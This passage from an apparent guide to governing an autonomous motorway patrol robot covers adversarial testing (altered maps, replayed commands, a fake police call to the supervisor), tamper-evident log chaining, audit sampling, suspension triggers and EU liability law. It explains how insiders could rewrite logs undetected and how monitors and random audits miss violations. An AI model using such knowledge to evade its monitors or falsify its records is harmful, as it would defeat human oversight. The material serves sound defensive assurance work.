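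Testers should then try to send the robot outside its limits. They could enter a destination in the service area, load an altered map or replay an old command. One of them should also phone the supervisor, claim to be a police officer and ask for help finding a stolen car, because testing the robot alone would not test the people and their rules.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping such cases by cause, so that nobody mistakes 50 versions of one trick for broad coverage. It also warns that these physical tests need their own precautions. Even a well-designed set of cases covers only the methods testers think of, and a supervisor who expects a test call may be more careful than usual.

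### Logs that reveal tampering

After deployment, the agency depends on logs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what they should contain, including software and hardware versions, the task, proposed and completed actions, authorisations, interventions, times and outcomes. If the logs include proposed actions, an auditor can count the attempts the monitor blocked.

Software can make tampering visible by adding a short code to each log entry, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone deletes a trip into the service area, the later codes no longer match. Someone with full access could rewrite the log and recalculate every code, so the agency should send the latest code to an outside auditor each evening. An insider could then alter only that day's missions, about 27, without detection.

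The codes protect false entries as well as true ones. If the positioning drifts, the robot may record that it stayed on its stretch while it was really in the service area. A fixed camera at each end of the stretch would provide a separate check. Missing supporting information can also weaken a log. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a complete record of a gripper's force cannot support a claim about safe contact because the calibration file is lost.

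A permanent log could also break the robot's data limit if it included number plates. The log should instead give each reading a random number and record when the system deleted the plate. A code calculated from the plate would not be much safer, because the current British format allows about 1.2 billion combinations and an ordinary computer could try them all in minutes.

### Comparing the log with the scope table

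Every night, software can compare the logged speeds, positions, light levels and messages with the scope table. It should use a dated table signed by a manager, not the robot's map, so that it also detects trips into areas someone has added to the map.

The comparison does not show why an officer looked up a plate or whether a driver felt obliged to stop. An outside auditor can examine these questions in a sample of missions and should choose the sample, as in a police audit. Purely random samples often miss rare events. If 10 of the year's 10,000 missions contain a hidden violation and the auditor examines 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 26%.

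The auditor should therefore add missions on which the robot came close to a limit, lost its satellite signal or ended early. This would still miss a violation on a mission whose records all looked ordinary.

Operators should also test any software they buy for this work. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit records and similar controls for AI systems in use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic conditions. The controls also rarely linked a warning during operation to a responsible person and to the evidence for compliance.

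### When to suspend the robot

The agency should decide in advance what will stop the patrols, because after an incident managers may find reasons to continue. It could suspend the robot whenever it confirms a violation, finds a break in the log's codes or discovers unapproved software. Whoever can suspend the robot should not have to meet a target for completed patrols.

The agency needs a numerical trigger for suspending patrols, such as four blocked attempts in a month. At the earlier rate of ten attempts a year, the robot would reach four by chance in about 1% of months, causing a false alarm about once every eight years. If a fault tripled the rate to 30 a year, the robot would reach four in about 24% of months, so detecting the fault would take about four months on average.

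A lower trigger would detect the fault sooner but cause more false alarms. No trigger based on blocked attempts would work in fog if the robot and its monitor used the same camera.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that, after an incident, the operator make people safe before preserving the evidence and looking for causes. The operator should then test the correction before the robot returns to work. The survey also warns against blaming only the component that made the last visible error. For example, if the robot entered the service area after a phone call, the causes might include a missing rule and an overworked supervisor.

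### Approval after a change

After a change, the agency needs to repeat only the tests behind the claims that the change affects.

| Change | Sub-claims to reopen | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New camera software | Places, people, data | Obstacle and signal-loss tests; a check of what the software stores |
| A loudspeaker | Actions, authority | Tests of every message; video of drivers' reactions |
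| Patrols in the service area | All six | Trials among parked cars and pedestrians |
| Number plates kept for 30 days | Data | Legal review; tests of deletion and access |

Abeywickrama and colleagues outline a way to automate part of this for their nuclear inspection robot. Each claim links to the monitor or proof that supports it. An alert from the monitor reopens the claim, and after an update, the software sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide which evidence to replace first, based on its cost and importance for safety.

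So far, the researchers have built only the pre-deployment part, a tool that redraws the argument when certain specifications or results change. The tool could save a lot of work, because people now update most safety cases by hand. But it would also copy any mismatch between a formula and its description into the new diagram.

If the agency re-approves a robot only after a listed change, it will miss changes in use that develop through habit. For example, supervisors could gradually start using the robot to look for dumped rubbish, and no version number would change. The agency could give every approval an expiry date and, before renewing it, compare the jobs the robot did that year with its permitted task.

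### European rules for makers and operators

If the motorway were in the European Union, the agency would also have to follow several laws that start to apply at different times. As of December 2026, the main dates are:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules for products placed on the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
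| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices; deadline for AI requirements in machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery mostly places duties on manufacturers. They must design for foreseeable misuse and supply instructions that cover proper use and precautions. The regulation excludes motor vehicles, but EU law generally uses that term only for vehicles designed to exceed 25 km/h. The motorway robot's top speed is 18 km/h, so it would probably count as machinery.

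An operator also becomes a manufacturer if it builds a robot for its own use or substantially modifies an existing one. It then has to repeat the conformity procedure and the technical documentation, as Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* explains.

Makers of some learning machines will need outside certification. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) interprets this requirement as covering any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions. But the legal categories refer to "self-evolving behaviour", so a maker might argue that they exclude a network that no longer learns after sale. An agency should ask the supplier which interpretation it followed.

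Machinery law also requires manufacturers to enable a log of safety software versions that covers five years after each upload. The log is for regulators, so an operator that wants access should have that written into the contract. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the log requirement and another on cybersecurity because the relevant standards would arrive too late. RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business* still lists cybersecurity among the requirements that start in January.

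The regulation leaves rules on how machines are used largely to member states, although other EU law requires employers to provide suitable equipment and maintain it. An operator therefore cannot treat the maker's conformity mark as approval of its own patrol plan.

The AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop or sell AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must suspend use and report it. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

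Those duties will not apply to many robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery out of the AI Act's main rules for products. If a robot is high-risk only because AI controls its collision avoidance, the Act's ordinary duties for deployers do not apply to it. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law, on matters such as risk management, logs and incident reports, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical robots stay under the AI Act's main rules.

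Trade unions object to the gap. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that explains why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) instead presents the aim as reorganising duties while keeping the essential safety requirements for machinery in force. Makers must therefore still address the risk of collision, but the detailed AI duties may apply up to 19 months later than the rest of the regulation. An agency that buys a robot in that period can require the missing records by contract.

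A robot can still be high-risk because of how people use it. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the uses for which duties start on 2 December 2027, although the Act covers only certain systems in each field. If the motorway agency added face recognition to its number plate reader, the robot would probably become high-risk even if its wheels and brakes stayed the same.

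Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force could therefore use an older high-risk system that does not comply for more than two years after the duties begin for new ones.

### Liability beyond the instructions for use

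Suppose the maker's instructions restrict the motorway robot to a closed hard shoulder, but the supervisor sends it into the service area at a police officer's request and it injures a child. The child's family would probably have a strong claim against the agency, which used the robot where the maker had excluded its use and nobody had tested it. National law would decide that claim. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed EU directive on AI liability.

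The maker could be liable too. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Software counts as a product, and courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product. If operators often send such robots into neighbouring areas, a court might conclude that the robot should have rejected the destination. The maker would have a much better defence if the agency had bypassed a lock to send the robot there.

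If both a defect and the agency's decision caused the injury, the family could still recover the full amount from the maker, which could then seek a contribution from the agency. An operator that substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. These rules also apply to police robots, even those that are designed specially for police work and not covered by machinery law.

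Who pays may depend on the robot's records. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. But the agency may hold the best evidence of who approved the trip, and it has a reason not to keep that evidence if it expects a claim. The outside auditor should therefore hold a copy of the log and of every dated scope table.
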